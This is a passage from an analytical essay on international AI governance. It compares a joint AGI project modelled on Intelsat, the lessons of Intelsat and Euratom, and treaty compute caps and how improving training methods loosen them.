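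Policing a developer's aims is harder than counting the FLOP it uses. MacAskill suggests periodic audits during training and supervisors from the project inside each company, which seems manageable because only a handful of companies could afford such training runs. He compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works without defining every possible fraud. But he concedes that the list of forbidden abilities might be incomplete, and that a third party might retrain a permitted model to do forbidden work. A more immediate problem is that a model that is very good at programming is already partway to doing AI research, and companies would be reluctant to give up one of their most valuable products.

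### Who does the work

MAGIC would recruit leading researchers to a single facility. Hausenloy and colleagues propose computers isolated from the internet, research teams that know only their own part of the work, and close monitoring of the staff's private lives. Researchers who revealed secrets could go to prison, and those who left could not take similar jobs elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak, kept its purpose secret from 1942 to 1946. The example is only partly reassuring, because some of those workers were Soviet spies.

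Some of the safety research would be dangerous to publish. Suppose MAGIC's staff found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller and more understandable model. Anyone who learned the method might use it to make the largest models far more powerful. The staff would therefore vet their results before sharing them, even with scientists from member states.

A single secretive laboratory may also be slow to have new ideas. The authors agree that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Such a network would be harder to secure and control.

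MacAskill would instead hire one or more existing companies, and mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possibilities. The project would own the resulting models. If Ash won the contract, its experienced team could carry on with more money and larger data centres, and the project would not have to build a laboratory from scratch. Hiring Alder as well might preserve some variety, but could bring back some of the competition. *Should there be just one western AGI project* points out that even teams inside one project might race each other.

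MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project, since slow or incompetent decisions could let a competitor catch up or lead to an AI takeover. His remedy, described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries influence over only a few decisions and let the United States run the project from day to day. Those countries would have a say in choosing the contractor, deploying a model and limiting what values developers may train into it.

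The draft treaty does not list pausing a training run among these major decisions. A safety policy, which would need a two-thirds vote, might require a pause, and other founders could shut down the data centres. Otherwise, the United States could decide alone whether to stop. That would be quick, but it would leave the main benefit of the monopoly to one government's judgement.

Whoever has that power also needs to know when to use it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a team separate from the people who manage the risks estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. It also recommends writing plans in advance for the discovery of an unacceptable risk, the theft of model weights and a rival's development of AGI. Either design could adopt these measures.

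### Where the data centres stand

Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral and secure site for MAGIC, and give Singapore as an example because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China. Singapore has little spare land or electricity, which would matter more to a laboratory planning the largest training runs in history than to one working on models of 2023's size.

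MacAskill would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and spread the rest among the other founders. He expects this to make the plan more attractive to the US government, and notes that electricity is cheaper and easier to expand there than in most of the other likely founding countries. To guard against an American seizure, he relies on the shutdown switches and on dividing the encrypted weights among the founders.

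### What members and non-members receive

The first benefits from MAGIC would be scientific discoveries, perhaps new medicines, made with narrow AI. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that members can share knowledge with one more country at almost no cost. If the staff later built general systems that they could control, members would divide the economic gains equitably, but the paper gives no formula. Not every member would see the research. To protect secrets, Hausenloy and colleagues propose that many countries join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced work. They expect the other countries to accept this in return for greater safety and a share of the gains.

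Intelsat for AGI has more specific terms. Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, some influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. Companies could buy non-voting shares. A country that stayed out would be "in good standing" if it verifiably stayed below the compute threshold unless it had permission to exceed it, and did not attack members. It could then trade in AI products and buy restricted online access to the project's models. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.

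Countries in good standing would together hold 10 per cent of the equity, half divided equally between countries and half by population. If the project earned $1 trillion a year and 5 billion people lived in these countries, their share would average $20 a person a year. Access to the models and to trade would probably matter more to these countries than the money. Boria would lose all AI-related trade if it kept training above the threshold, but that threat would be weak if Boria could make its own chips and models.

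Paying investors from profits also gives the members a financial reason to avoid delays. Governments that had put hundreds of billions of dollars into the project, and companies holding shares in it, would lose income every month that it delayed a finished model. MAGIC would face less of this pressure in its early years because it would not depend on selling general-purpose AI.

### Whether an international project is the best alternative

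MacAskill compares a project led by a coalition of democracies with three other ways to develop AGI. The considerations he thinks most important are these:

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition's project | Disadvantages of the coalition's project |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Makes dictatorship by one country less likely; has more legitimacy; more likely to share benefits formally; may gain a larger lead by pooling resources | More bureaucracy; more participants who might leak secrets |
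| Private companies under regulation | More likely to achieve a monopoly, with less racing and more time for safety; government involvement may improve security | More concentrated power and more opportunity to abuse it; less innovation |
| A global project led by the United Nations | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimacy; less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

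MacAskill tentatively concludes that the international project is the best feasible option, and says that many of his details are surely wrong. His main doubts are about the concentration of power, how unusual the regime would be, and how good its decisions would be. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve the problem of keeping AI under control. Both changes make the extra months less valuable.

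Another Forethought note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, finds it very unclear whether merging Western developers would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. The note covers only Western developers, but Intelsat for AGI would be more or less such a merger if China were not included. Kokotajlo also opposes a monopoly, even though he wants a much longer slowdown than MacAskill. He would let companies in several countries catch up with the frontier while an agreement between the United States and China held all of them back.

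## What Intelsat and Euratom show about joint ownership

MacAskill took Intelsat as his model, which, unlike MAGIC, really existed. Many countries owned Intelsat jointly, and for more than a decade from the mid-1960s it had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications, although the United States could have built the system alone. In 1957, six European states had gone further on paper by creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, and giving it legal ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium on their territory.

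Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, calls Intelsat a "proof of concept", meaning that several states can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology and achieve their aims. A joint monopoly on frontier AI would have a harder task, because it would also have to keep capable rivals out for as long as the technology stayed dangerous.

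### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the summer of 1960, AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told the US communications regulator that it planned a global satellite network. Its Telstar satellites flew in a relatively low orbit and moved across the sky, so ground stations needed costly antennas that could swivel to follow them, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, stays above one spot on the ground, so stations can use a simpler fixed antenna. But the technology for lower orbits was further along, and most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to wait for a geosynchronous system, which suited poorer countries.

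President Kennedy's government did want to reach those countries. The historian Slotten's *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity* describes how it dropped the previous administration's policy of treating satellites as ordinary telecommunications, partly because of competition with the Soviet Union. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race. He accepted proposals for a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* made it national policy to build that system with other countries, and created a private company, COMSAT, to do so. Telephone companies and other carriers got half of the shares and the public got the rest. The President appointed three of the 15 directors.

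No ally had pressed for this. COMSAT raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale and ordered its first satellite before any other country had signed up. Forethought explains the choice mainly by Washington's desire for influence. Washington wanted developing countries to see American television and stay out of the communist camp, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that aim. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 342* (1966) was still directing departments to help less-developed nations get satellite service early. The United States also needed some cooperation, because an international body allocated radio frequencies, with one vote per country, and a satellite link is useless without a ground station at the other end.

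Slotten points out in an account from the University of Otago that European governments were reluctant because they already had undersea cables to their colonies and former colonies. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

The United States therefore gave up less than "joint ownership" suggests. Its partners received a share of the profits, access to technical information, some votes, and contracts if their companies could match the best bids on price and quality. COMSAT managed the system, American rockets launched the satellites, and the US military kept its own satellites.

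This motive applies poorly to AI. Washington valued its lead in satellites for the influence it brought, and every country that joined Intelsat added to that influence. If Aldia's leaders think AGI will let them dominate Boria, sharing it with Boria would defeat the purpose. They would need a different reason to share, such as fear of losing control of the system or of an attack by Boria. Sharing with allies is easier to explain. Forethought notes that the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers for its advanced chips, whereas it needed no foreign technology for its satellites.

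### How the votes worked

The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the Act. According to Forethought, votes depended on expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to Hawaii increased the American share. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes.

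The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required only a majority of the votes cast for ordinary decisions, so the United States could win alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, the winning side's votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed at least one European vote. But if the committee had not agreed on the initial satellites, budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then go ahead with those three allies, so Europe could only delay these decisions.

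The same rule gave the United States a veto. If its share is *x* per cent, the other members together have 100 − *x*, and they need at least *x* + 12.5 to act without it. That is possible only if *x* is 43.75 or less. The agreement limited countries that joined later to 17 per cent of the votes, and Forethought reports that the American share could therefore never fall below 50.5 per cent. However, reducing the starting share of 60.1 per cent by 17 per cent gives 49.9, and a floor of 50.5 implies a starting share of about 60.8. Either floor would have preserved the veto, but at 49.9 per cent the United States could not have won ordinary votes alone. This mattered little in practice because members took most decisions unanimously.

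In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Those took effect in February 1973.

| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| US votes | 60.1% at first | No more than 40% on the board of governors |
| One country, one vote | No | Yes, in an assembly that set general policy |
| Manager | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
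| Separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

Forethought concludes from this that a small group can agree quickly, and that provisional terms let it postpone the hardest disputes. Both lessons seem right. The voting rules are also a workable template for a project in which one member is much stronger than the rest.

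The promise to renegotiate is harder to copy. Europe accepted it because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position at the next negotiation. The United States wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible, and they lasted eight and a half years, three years beyond the agreement's target. Nothing irreversible happened to Europe in that time, but if an AI project built AGI under its interim terms, the strongest member might never again need the others' consent. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be unwilling to offer such a deal if it expects its dominance to grow. The United States' partners would also have little reason to believe the offer.

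### What protected the monopoly

In the 1960s, the monopoly rested largely on American rockets. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965), sent to US departments in September 1965, governed American help for foreign communications satellites. Under the version issued two years later, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967), officials could refuse technology, export licences or launches for any satellite that conflicted with the single global system. They judged each case individually, although Forethought's timeline calls the policy a prohibition. The 1967 version also allowed the United States to keep separate government satellites for needs that commercial ones could not meet.

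Advanced chips would be a point of control in an AI regime, as American rockets were for Intelsat, but the rockets worked this way only until others built their own. France and Germany launched their Symphonie satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and by 1979 Europe had developed its own launcher, Ariane.

The treaty itself offered weaker protection. Under Article XIV, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), a member that wanted a separate international system had to consult the other members first, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The assembly then gave its findings as recommendations. Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, calls this a veto power but doubts that Intelsat could have enforced it against a determined member. The wording supports his doubt. Domestic systems had to meet only a technical test, and the agreement did not apply to satellites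 used solely for national security.

That last exemption limits what the case shows about AI. Governments could share commercial satellites because their armed forces did not have to rely on them. An AI treaty with the same exemption would let Aldia's army train any model it liked, and a general-purpose model built for the army could do everything the treaty was meant to prevent. Without the exemption, Aldia's generals would have to depend on a laboratory in which Boria had a vote, and Intelsat's members never had to accept anything similar.

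### How the monopoly ended

Competition began with domestic and regional systems. Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972 and the United States followed in 1974. Intelsat approved Western Europe's Eutelsat in 1979, and soon afterwards South-East Asia's Palapa and the Arab states' Arabsat. The Soviet Union's international system, Intersputnik, stayed small. Forethought points out that most Soviet long-distance communications were domestic, so the country had little need for an international system.

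The United States then opened the main market itself. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest". Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging its members not to take part in any that linked the United States and Europe. Katkin reports that all 109 members except the United States supported it. Intelsat never used its formal procedure against the newcomers. Under a US law of the period, reproduced by IP Mall, if the President went ahead with a separate system without the assembly's approval, the Secretary of State had to send Congress a report giving the reasons and a plan to limit the damage.

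The US executive branch at first proposed keeping the new systems off the public telephone network to limit the harm to Intelsat, according to a regulatory text that JAXA, the Japanese space agency, has published. The American company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. That year AT&T also completed the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which no satellite treaty covered. By 1996 such cables carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic as satellites did on overseas routes from the United States. By 1999 more than 200 commercial satellites were in geosynchronous orbit, and only 17 of them belonged to Intelsat.

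By then Intelsat's managers wanted to be free of the treaty too. Customers could go elsewhere, while the managers had to negotiate decisions among 143 members in full view of competitors. They also had to charge everyone the same prices, so competition on busy routes forced prices down on remote ones as well. The members agreed in 1999 to turn Intelsat into a private company, and the US Congress passed a law in 2000 to make sure it happened on American terms. Intelsat became private in July 2001, and private investors bought the satellites for $5 billion in 2005.

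New technology would probably have ended the monopoly eventually, but the order of events still matters for anyone designing a joint AI laboratory. The founders had capped American votes at 40 per cent, and by 1999 heavier use elsewhere had reduced the American share to about 22 per cent. Neither the cap nor the smaller share gave the other members leverage over the United States when it changed its mind, because it could license its own companies and had the largest market. If Aldia decided to let Ash resume frontier training, Boria could not stop it with votes in the joint laboratory and would need some other way to put pressure on Aldia.

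A second problem is that Intelsat's rules covered satellites but not fibre cables, the cheaper substitute. Algorithmic progress could undermine a ban on large training runs in the same way, although the drafters of an AI treaty can at least anticipate it.

### What became of the promises to poorer countries

Intelsat had to serve every country at the same rates. When it became a company, a small treaty body called the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO) remained to protect "lifeline" countries, which had few or no other international connections. The company signed contracts guaranteeing them service. In 2005 Katkin examined these safeguards in detail and concluded that the world's connections were highly secure.

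Intelsat's later history is less reassuring. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its Director General complains that the company rejected the agreed formula for funding ITSO and pays an arbitrary, much lower amount. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) adds that the contract protecting lifeline customers is no longer in force and calls for new measures. This is one side's account of a dispute, and it doesn't show that any country has lost its service. But it shows how a promise can weaken once the body that made it has sold the assets. Non-members of "Intelsat for AGI" would depend on similar promises for their equity and access to models.

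### Euratom's ownership of nuclear material

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom treaty on 25 March 1957 (CVCE, *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, 1957). They had argued fiercely over whether the Community should control nuclear fuel. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the French delegation wanted a Community monopoly because it saw this as the best way to give every member access without discrimination and to check what each did with the material. The delegation also hoped that Euratom would carry as much weight in nuclear affairs as the United States or the Soviet Union.

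France largely got its way in the text. Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which a state can use to make bombs. Article 52, published by EUR-Lex (2016), sets up a Supply Agency with a right of option on ores and nuclear materials produced in the member states, so it can claim them before anyone else. The Agency also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, whether the material comes from inside or outside the Community. On paper, a German power company could buy American uranium only through the Agency.

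This resembles the Baruch Plan on a regional scale, but Article 87 gives anyone who properly holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject mainly to safeguards, safety rules and the Agency's option. The Community owns the fuel, but the power company decides how to use it and consumes it. The Agency also cannot ration fuel to slow the growth of nuclear power. Article 61, which falls under the treaty's *Provisions for the Encouragement of Progress in the Field of Nuclear Energy*, obliges it to meet all orders unless legal or material obstacles prevent it. The negotiators designed the monopoly to share out a scarce fuel fairly.

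By 1960 uranium had become plentiful worldwide, and that year the Agency introduced a simplified procedure. Buyers and sellers could negotiate directly and then send the contract to the Agency to conclude. The Agency widened this procedure in 1975. For most purposes, it no longer acted as a central buyer and instead checked and signed contracts that others had negotiated.

National programmes also continued. Governments paid for their own laboratories and chose their own reactors, and several bought American designs that ran on American enriched uranium. France tested an atomic bomb in February 1960 without breaking the treaty. The 1957 text on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, requires Euratom to ensure that materials do not go to purposes "other than those for which they are intended", which allows a state to use them for a bomb if it is open about that intention. Safeguards do not extend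 to material in military use, and the Community owns only material under safeguards.

### The Court keeps the powers alive

The treaty called for a review of the supply rules after seven years, when the governments could confirm or replace them, but they did neither. France considered the rules lapsed and made supply contracts without the Agency. In *Commission v France*, the European Court of Justice ruled in December 1971 that the rules stayed in force until the governments adopted new ones. In 1978 it ruled that member states could join a convention on protecting nuclear material only if the Community also joined for the matters within its powers, which included supply and safeguards.

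A later case had more practical effect. In the 1990s the German operator Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems wanted to buy cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union. The Agency did not want Europe to depend on that source, so it would approve the contract only if the uranium came from elsewhere. The company sued and lost its final appeal in 1999. The Agency could therefore still refuse a purchase four decades after the treaty, though it rarely used this power to run the market.

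An AI regime could borrow that part of Euratom. If a joint agency had to sign every large sale of advanced chips, it would know who held how many, and could refuse a buyer whose purchases made no sense for its declared business. Ash, Alder, Birch and Beech could all stay in business under this arrangement, so it suits a compute cap at least as well as a monopoly.

Legal title would add little. Suppose a treaty made Aldia and Boria joint owners of every advanced chip but left each laboratory an unlimited right to use the chips in its data centres. Ash would still have its engineers, code and training methods. If Aldia left the treaty, the chips on its soil would stay there, and Boria would have only a legal claim to them. Similarly, when the United Kingdom left Euratom, the withdrawal agreement ended the Community's ownership of special fissile materials there and gave ownership to those who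 already had the right to use them.

Model weights are even less suited to joint ownership. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what is left, but a laboratory could hand over a model's weights and keep a perfect copy. A joint AI body would have to control the knowledge and the people, and Euratom's members never gave up control of either.

### How far the proof of concept goes

Forethought judges Intelsat by its founders' aims, and by that standard it did well. Intelsat reached every inhabited continent in 1969, about two years later than the 1964 agreement had planned but in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet rival remained minor, and American influence spread. Hadshar and MacAskill say they are not arguing that an international AGI project is desirable.

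Washington's aims, however, were to spread a technology as fast as possible and to get there before its competitors, whereas the main reason for a monopoly on AGI is to let the developer slow down. Intelsat's members never had to keep a finished satellite on the ground for a year of checks while their investment earned nothing and a rival caught up. We therefore can't tell from Intelsat whether a joint owner would accept such a delay.

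Intelsat's history offers little guidance on enforcement against outsiders. A country could not run an international satellite network in secret, because others could see the launches and pick up the signals, and foreign telephone companies had to build stations to use it. A secret AI project needs no customers or foreign partners. When Eutelsat and PanAmSat appeared, Intelsat lost revenue and carried on. But a single unlicensed laboratory that built a dangerous system could do irreparable damage, so a joint AI monopoly could not survive the gradual entry of competitors that Intelsat tolerated for twenty years.

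Forethought replies to the military objection by suggesting a smaller membership, perhaps only the Five Eyes countries, with limited access for others. This would make secrets easier to share, but it would leave China, the main competitor, outside, as Intelsat left the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union's absence was harmless in the 1970s because it had little interest in a global telephone system, whereas China wants frontier AI.

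Neither Intelsat nor Euratom persuaded a capable government to stop. Europe could not build a satellite network in 1964, the American armed forces kept theirs, and France went on to build its bomb. AT&T was the only capable developer that had to give way, and its own government forced it to. Congress passed a law that replaced AT&T's plan with a new company and let the carriers buy half of that company, which had a working satellite in orbit within three years. Aldia could deal with Ash and Alder in much the same way, but it would still need a reason to believe that Boria was doing the same with Birch and Beech.

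## Setting a shared cap on computing power

A compute cap would require less of Aldia and Boria than a joint laboratory. They would share no profits or secrets, and Ash, Alder, Birch and Beech would all stay in business. The two governments would have to agree on a limit and keep to it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) makes such a limit the main provision of a draft treaty. The governments would also have to settle which calculations count towards the limit and what happens when better methods get more out of each calculation, because the limit means little without those terms.

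Two later proposals are more detailed. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until people can build it safely. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but his limits would allow much more frontier work.

### What counts towards the limit

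Developers train a modern model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a vast dataset. In post-training, developers adapt it, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. If a cap covered only pre-training, developers could move their effort to post-training.

Scher and colleagues apply the cap to any process that adjusts a model's weights through learning, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings. They also count low-precision operations in full, so a developer gains no room under the cap by switching to them.

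Models that already exist get a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies, so the draft restricts only large modifications. But the limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs. Ash could propose ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same old model, and it would be up to the inspectors to refuse.

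Aguirre avoids this problem by adding up all the computing that went into a model. According to the appendices to Keep the Future Human, the total for a fine-tuned model includes the original training, the fine-tuning and any computing used to prepare the data. If a developer "distils" a large model by training a smaller one on its outputs, the smaller model's total includes the large model's training. Ash therefore could not use a forbidden model to produce a seemingly lawful one.

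Most experiments fall outside both caps. Aguirre does not count trial models that people look at and discard. Scher and colleagues require no approval for runs below 10²² FLOP. If Ash's data centre delivers 10²⁴ FLOP a day, it could do a hundred such runs a day without approval. Laboratories find better methods through experiments like these, so a cap on each run does little to slow the search for better methods. An annual budget for all of a developer's computing would slow it, but inspectors would have to account for every chip's time.

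The two proposals also differ on running finished models. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models freely, because in August 2025 these did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is less reliable now, because OpenAI's agents have since improved quickly at research tasks.

Aguirre would limit a system to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on just a few. If each copy needed eight chips, about 12,000 connected copies could work together within Aguirre's limit. The limit would rule out the very largest systems but leave plenty of room for automated AI research.

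### A halt or a slower pace

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training forbidden | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Oversight begins | Approval needed above 10²² FLOP | Reports required above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Up to 10²³ FLOP a run | Counts towards the model's total |
| Running models | No cap | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Research into better methods | Restricted | No general limit |

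The MIRI draft would ban every training run large enough for Aguirre to require a report. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained with current methods to become dangerous only above that level, and because it leaves a margin in case methods improve. In August 2025, this limit was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

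The lower line, 10²² FLOP, is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach it, so few people would cross it by accident. Above it, a laboratory would have to hand over its training code and data for inspection and could use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. In the example, Boria could therefore block a medium-sized commercial model at Alder. The draft allows exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, which may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Either government could veto these exceptions too.

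Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* presents the cap as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low, and relies on legal liability and licences to address that danger. He would start the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold MacAskill's draft treaty also uses.

A cap at that level does nothing until developers reach it. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that rate, a laboratory whose largest run was 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the cap in about 20 months.

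A laboratory that reaches the cap would keep improving its AI through better methods. Effective compute is the amount of training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with older methods. If actual compute quadruples every year and better methods triple what each calculation achieves, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At the cap, it grows only threefold a year, so a thousandfold gain takes 6.3 years instead of 2.8. If methods improve sixteenfold a year, the same gain takes 2.5 years instead of 1.7. The cap slows progress in both cases, but much less in the second, and it shifts the competition from buying chips to finding better methods.

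A low cap would not pause AI development either, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The MIRI cap would push new models behind the frontier, and they would then start catching up with it.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical cap. But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a better model every year, while the power of a 150-kiloton explosion doesn't change.

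Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which Scher and colleagues use in their draft. If the factor is *r*, then after 12 ÷ log₁₀ *r* months a fixed cap allows capabilities that would have needed ten times as much compute when the cap was set. The table shows both ends of Barnett's range and two illustrative rates in between.

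| Yearly gain from better methods | Time until the cap has the effect of one 10 times higher | Time until it has the effect of one 1,000 times higher | Where a 10²⁴ cap must be after three years to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 6.3 years | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6 times | 15 months | 3.9 years | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
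| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

The third column shows how long it would take for models that need 10²⁷ FLOP today, Aguirre's limit, to fit under the MIRI cap, which is a thousand times lower. At three of the four rates, it would take less than four years.

Some of this loosening has probably happened already. Eleven months after the MIRI draft appeared in November 2025, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a November 2025 run of 2.7 × 10²⁴ at the slowest rate, 5 × 10²⁴ at sixfold a year and 13 × 10²⁴ at sixteenfold a year. DeepSeek-R1, which the cap would have excluded, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues expected the cap to loosen, which is one reason they set it below the frontier.

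Training methods are unlikely to reach their efficiency limits soon enough to keep a fixed cap effective. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the same as the MIRI limit. If that rough estimate is right, a sufficiently efficient method could train a system with human abilities without exceeding the cap. The research note also estimates that better software could raise effective compute about a trillionfold, which would take about 25 years at a threefold increase each year.

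### Whether progress would slow under a cap

All of these rates come from years when laboratories were also increasing their compute. A cap might slow the search for better methods, because the value of some ideas becomes clear only in very large runs. If so, the table's estimates are too pessimistic. But laboratories that could no longer get ahead by buying chips would have more reason to spend money on research. No frontier developer has worked under a binding cap, so nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

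The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Finke puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. A shortage of chips has evidently not stopped progress there. This is weak evidence about a universal cap, though, because Chinese developers could learn from laboratories with more chips, which would not exist under such a cap.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A jump like that could undo most of a safety margin before the parties had time to meet. A cap designed around steady threefold progress should therefore leave room for at least one such jump.

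### Lowering the cap, restricting research or testing models

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

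Scher and colleagues value the veto because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure, but it makes them equally hard to tighten. If Aldia disliked a lower cap, it could withhold its approval and the old cap would return after 30 days. Under a fixed cap, models become more capable if the governments do nothing. A treaty could reverse this default by including a yearly reduction that continued unless both governments agreed to stop it.

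The treaty would still have to specify the size of the reduction. If the cap fell by a factor of three each year while methods improved by a factor of sixteen, the permitted models would have 28 times the intended effective compute after two years. Governments would also face pressure to raise the cap. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari cites advisers who recommend raising that threshold to 10²⁶.

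Lowering the cap on a schedule also works only for a limited time. At the threefold rate, the MIRI cap would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in three years, and 16 unmonitored H100 chips could do a run of that size in under a month. At the sixteenfold rate, the same chips could do the largest permitted run after three years in about four hours. Enforcing such a cap would mean monitoring small businesses and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

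They therefore want to restrict research itself. The draft covers new methods for training more capable general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across computers in different places, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research, but work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

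This remedy deals with the cause of the problem. Even partial success would help a great deal. If restrictions cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the cap would take 5.7 years to loosen tenfold instead of 2.1 years. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

The ban would have serious drawbacks, however. Scher and colleagues admit that it might have to be fairly broad within AI, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. The rules would also have to cover many people. By their estimate, the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Barnett warns that rules aimed at human researchers will be far less effective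 if AI systems can do the research. The limits on research therefore depend on stopping AI development before AI can do much of that work, and allowing existing models to run freely is a bigger risk than it was in 2025.

The third possibility is to cap measured capability. Aldia and Boria could agree, for example, that no model may pass a certain test of its ability to do AI research. Such a rule would not loosen as methods improved, and it would allow large models that are harmless. But inspectors can test a model only after it exists, and by then it may already be dangerous. Barnett argues that its owner could never prove to a rival that every copy had been deleted. A test may also understate what a model can do, since people sometimes find better ways of using an old model long after its release.

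Tests are more useful as a warning. The MIRI draft lets the technical body examine models during and after permitted training, pause a run that shows worrying abilities, and use the results to revise the compute limits. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP matched last year's models trained with 10²⁴, the parties would know that training methods had improved tenfold and could lower the cap to match. Testing small models is safer than waiting to see what the largest can do.

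### Equal and proportional caps

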